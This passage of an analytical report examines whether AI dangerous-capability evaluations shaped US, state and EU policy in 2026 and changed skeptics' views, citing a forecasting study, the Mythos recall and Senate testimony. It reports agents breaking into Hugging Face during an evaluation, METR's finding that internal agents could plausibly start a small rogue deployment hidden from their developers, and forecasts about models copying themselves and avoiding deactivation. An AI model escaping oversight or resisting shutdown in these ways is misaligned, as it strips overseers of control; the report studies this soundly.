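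A second group of critics is more concerned about the quality of the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute similarly complained that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it can't see.

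The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret apply much less to the threshold, and hardly at all to the criteria for choosing trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

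### What became law

The if-then approach has had more lasting effects in California, New York and the European Union. Most of their rules date from 2025, when the federal government was moving away from safety testing. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that September. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and set capability thresholds. They must also report serious incidents to the state and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model.

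The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban on release.

| | Does it require tests? | Who sets the threshold? | Can a result stop a release? |
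|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must explain and summarize their risk assessments, and carry out what their frameworks promise | The developer | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | The developer | Much the same as California |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
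| US order and framework of 2026 | No; developers can volunteer for classified cyber tests | The director of the NSA | Not under the order itself |

The two state laws are therefore mainly about disclosure. They make a company's voluntary framework enforceable, which the Seoul pledges did not, but a company can still write a weak framework and comply with it. The European rules go further because the AI Act itself requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Act also gives the Commission's recall power a statutory basis, which is roughly what Anthropic said the June directive lacked.

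Test results do not seem to have been the main reason for SB 53 either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes it as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check their claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. On this account, California passed the law because it had too little evidence and wanted more, which is also why Britain set up its institute. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

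### Three explanations for 2026

The 2026 reversal is the best support for the claim that evaluation results change policy, because the government acted after strong results. The clearest test of the claim is to compare models with equal results. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did equally well in the UK institute's first tests on a simulated company network. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public without any known federal objection, but the White House opposed giving Mythos to 70 more companies. In June an official was still saying that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

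The public scores alone don't explain why officials treated the two companies so differently, though the comparison is imperfect. Mythos Preview was ahead on some harder tests, a later version did better on the same network, and the June directive applied to newer models. Officials may also have had classified results.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the model explains more of the difference. A company that turns down sales gives officials some reason to believe its warning. In 2025 Anthropic announced worrying biology results for a model it was selling, and the US government responded very differently. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the directive on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Even if he is right, officials were responding to what Anthropic said and did. But Anthropic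 withheld Mythos because of its own test results, so those results still had an indirect effect.

The subject of the results probably mattered too. Mythos threatened banks, government networks and software that officials use every day, and Bessent led much of the response because he feared for the financial system. Nobody had a comparable demonstration in biology. Officials seem to have found flaws in real products more persuasive than high scores on tests that stand in for the real task.

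Security rivalry best explains the form the intervention took. The June directive applied to foreigners, so by its terms an American criminal could still use Fable 5. Anthropic had recently added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The same report said that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, the jailbreak was more a trigger for the directive than the underlying reason for it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also attributes the policy partly to anxiety about China's access and uncertainty about what the technology can do. Rivalry worked against regulation as well, since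 Trump gave competitiveness as his reason for canceling the stricter order.

The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the directive. The request to OpenAI two weeks later gives his denial some support, because a grudge against Anthropic would not explain that request.

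The evidence for electoral pressure is weaker. Axios and Platformer describe growing public hostility to AI, and according to Platformer, that hostility was putting Trump at odds with his own supporters. But much of the anger was about data centers, and a secret, voluntary test of hacking ability would have done little to reduce it.

Most likely, test results led Anthropic to withhold Mythos, that decision and the model's evident usefulness to hackers got officials' attention, and rivalry with China shaped what they did next. On this account, evaluations played an important part, but that does not show that the US government accepted the wider case about catastrophic risk. Its new rules do not cover pandemics or AI that escapes human control.

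The British government has tested models for longer than any other, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a similar position in September 2026. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was responding to a former Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction. Narayan said that the risks had grown and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient", so countries had to build up their defenses. He was worried about cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that go beyond their instructions, all of which his government's institute tests for. He still thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to conclude from these risks that AI threatens human existence. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency next year to seek an international agreement on AI, but the White House has reportedly told members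 to avoid new global rules.

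## Whether evaluation results changed skeptics' minds

Officials can act on a test result without accepting the broader argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk, so their decisions are little evidence of whether tests persuade skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out what would change skeptics' minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why.

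### Forecasters who disagreed

The "concerned" group consisted of 11 experts referred by the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The skeptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) and two experts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

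They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Company frameworks cover far smaller harms, with some starting at thousands of deaths, so a result that matters a great deal to a company's policy may hardly affect this estimate.

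The concerned group's median risk estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk received after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates. Nearly all the answers were due by 2030. The best question for bringing the groups together was about dangerous-capability evaluations, specifically whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

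| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator reaches this conclusion by the end of 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if it does | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if it doesn't | 22.8% | 0.1% |

A positive finding would make the median skeptic ten times as worried, which supports the idea that tests can persuade people whom theoretical arguments don't. But the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence came from the other outcome, in which years pass without the finding and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. For a typical pair, Rosenberg and colleagues expected learning the answer to narrow the gap in risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. If METR did find the abilities, that pair would end up about 30 points apart, because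 the concerned member's estimate would rise a lot and the skeptic's would barely rise in percentage points.

These are a few people's guesses about how they would react, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But real results from the 2025 laboratory trial did make some forecasters less worried about an outbreak.

Both groups also put a lot of weight on whether other people changed their minds. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would become much less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer wouldn't affect their estimate. A question about cyberattacks ranked near the bottom for both groups, which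 is a problem for supporters of evaluations because the strongest results of 2026 were in cybersecurity.

### The METR question in 2026

As of early December 2026, METR has not concluded that models have all three abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to an answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, which studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes a further judgment that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

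So the models of early 2026 fell short on the third ability, at least against a determined company. But METR assessed agents on the companies' own computers, and the forecasters' question is about models operating outside them. The question is also ambiguous about what counts as avoiding deactivation. An agent that rents servers from several firms and restarts its copies when one firm cuts it off has avoided deactivation in a sense, and this is far easier than breaking into a guarded data center and staying there. A worried forecaster might count renting servers as a yes, while a skeptic might insist on the break-in.

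METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The forecasters' question stays open until the end of 2030.

### Doubts about what models can do

Test results are most relevant to skeptics who think the models are weaker than their makers claim. Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable on problems that differ from their training data. Yann LeCun argues that such models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan well. People can hold either view and still care about AI risk. Marcus, for example, asked the US Senate for AI regulation in 2023.

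A test can refute a specific prediction, such as that a language model will never find an unknown flaw in a widely used product, but it can't refute LeCun's view about the route to human-level intelligence. A model might be excellent at hacking and still lack the understanding LeCun has in mind. If LeCun is right, that is a good reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence, but it doesn't justify ignoring a hacking result, because an attacker doesn't need a machine with human-level intelligence.

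In 2026 Marcus and LeCun both reacted to Claude Mythos with suspicion. Marcus collected doubts from security researchers, and better test results could resolve many of them. Such results could not settle LeCun's accusation of fear mongering, because it was about Amodei's motives.

### Doubts about the step from capability to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a different kind of skepticism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish what a model can do from the power it has, which depends on what people let it control. They also want most protections outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely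 more on email filters and other defenses that work whoever wrote the message.

Someone with this view can accept every score on a dangerous-capability test. Defenders can use the scores to decide what to prepare for, but the scores don't show that the defenders will fail. Evidence about the defenders would be more relevant, such as how quickly companies give AI systems control over important work, or how much harm gets past existing protections. The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides, because agents got past a real company's defenses but did little known damage.

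The skeptics in the forecasting study had similar doubts. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. They still gave a median 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. But their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Even if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3 percent.

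A capability test therefore addresses a point that many of these skeptics, like Britain's AI minister, had already accepted. In November the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) said in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that he increasingly doubted that people should be debating whether AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate.

### The demand for claims that could be wrong

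Heidy Khlaaf's objection is partly about what counts as science. She complained that Anthropic left out false-alarm rates and comparisons with existing tools when it announced Mythos. In effect, she was asking for falsifiable claims, meaning claims that some possible observation would prove wrong.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can meet this standard if the evaluators say beforehand which result would count against their conclusion. They often haven't. Reed and colleagues found no such result in any of the three company reports they checked, so Khlaaf's complaint is fair on this point. METR's judgment about rogue deployments comes closer to meeting the standard, because it covers particular months and names things the agents could not do. Still, words like "plausibly" and "highly robust" are vague enough that METR could reconcile its judgment with many different outcomes.

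Capability tests cannot disprove a forecast of extinction early enough to be useful, because a forecaster who gives no date can always say the danger will come with a later model.

Skeptics should be equally precise. Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in is testable, since evaluators could put equally capable agents in a properly sealed system and see whether they get out. The claim that companies exaggerate danger for publicity is much harder to test if a company's silence, warnings and accidents all count as evidence for it. More evidence that the agents were capable wouldn't by itself contradict Khlaaf's view that the summer's events were failures of engineering and oversight, because dangerous equipment also needs good engineering.

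### The argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he was worried about unsafe practices and about people underestimating what AI could do. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

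In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball quotes Coxon's claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger put the chance of extinction in the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Ball complains that most coverage assumed the people who make the technology know best.

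He is right about what kind of evidence this was. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger and Hinton gave their judgment of a probability. Someone who doesn't trust AI researchers has no way to check either. Evaluations were supposed to reduce the need for such trust, but three years after companies and governments began running them, the warning that got the most attention relied heavily on it. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement calling for an international effort to manage the speed of AI development. That is an impressive number, but a skeptic would still have to trust the signers' judgment.

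Incidents mattered more at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the Hugging Face break-in "loomed large". The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers shouldn't have to pay for damage their systems cause. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that they would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

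Evaluators testified too. METR's president stressed the need for factual information about what people had observed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, cited a test result in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026). When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. This result concerns AI research and has no direct connection to weapons.

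The break-in happened during an evaluation, but the agents' actions outside the test evidently made a stronger impression than their scores. People can be alarmed by an incident without agreeing on what it shows. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues.

The most relevant evaluation that autumn did not clearly support either side. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither finding is much evidence for or against Coxon's claim, which was about where the companies were heading.

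### Whether warnings of doom are good for business

Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and that the danger of the product is taken as further proof of their genius. Investors may also pay more for a technology that sounds powerful, and a reputation for caution can attract customers. Anthropic's shares rose in early trading on the day it announced its training delay.

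The usual reply is that many of the people giving the warnings lost money or position by doing so. Axios reported that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. Hinton and Kokotajlo both left their companies partly to speak more freely. The industry also can't have invented the idea, though it may have made it more popular. Ball himself traces it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

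Stories about uncontrollable agents can also cost a developer money. The day before the Senate hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu. If Hawley's view of liability became law, every such incident would cost the developer more.

These replies show that the warnings are often sincere, not that they are correct. A company can also profit from a fear that its employees sincerely hold. The charge is therefore more persuasive as an explanation of which warnings companies promote than of why people like Coxon resign.

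Independent tests should help, because their results don't depend on the motives of the company that built the model, but the independence is incomplete. METR disclosed that companies could silently withdraw from its risk assessment before approving the release of their information, and that its need for good relationships with them affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, though, and pressure to avoid unflattering claims would tend to make a report milder, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies wanted their models to look frightening.

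### People who moved for other reasons

The clearest public change of mind that autumn was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

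Patel used a finding by the evaluator METR that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's progress, but he says progress in mathematics was also a really important reason he changed his mind. Models could barely solve problems from a high-school mathematics competition in 2024, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems with a $1 million reward.

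Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best. A researcher can often check by experiment whether a new training method works, without a deep theory of why. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

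Most dangerous-capability tests use a substitute for the real task, so people can dispute whether the substitute is a good one. In mathematics, the proof is the real task, and mathematicians outside the company can check it. Patel's evidence is less certain for AI research than for mathematics. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a reader who used AI at work every day and was "not seeing" anything like the change Patel described.

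Few participants in the 2023 forecasting study would have predicted that someone would change their mind this way. A question about whether AI would solve new mathematical problems had no value as evidence to the median skeptic, and a yes would have made the median concerned participant slightly less worried. But the participants were estimating the chance of catastrophe, while Patel changed his mind about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

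Some skeptics of rapid AI progress already accept much of the practical case for preparing for it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either probability was high enough for the world to need a serious plan.
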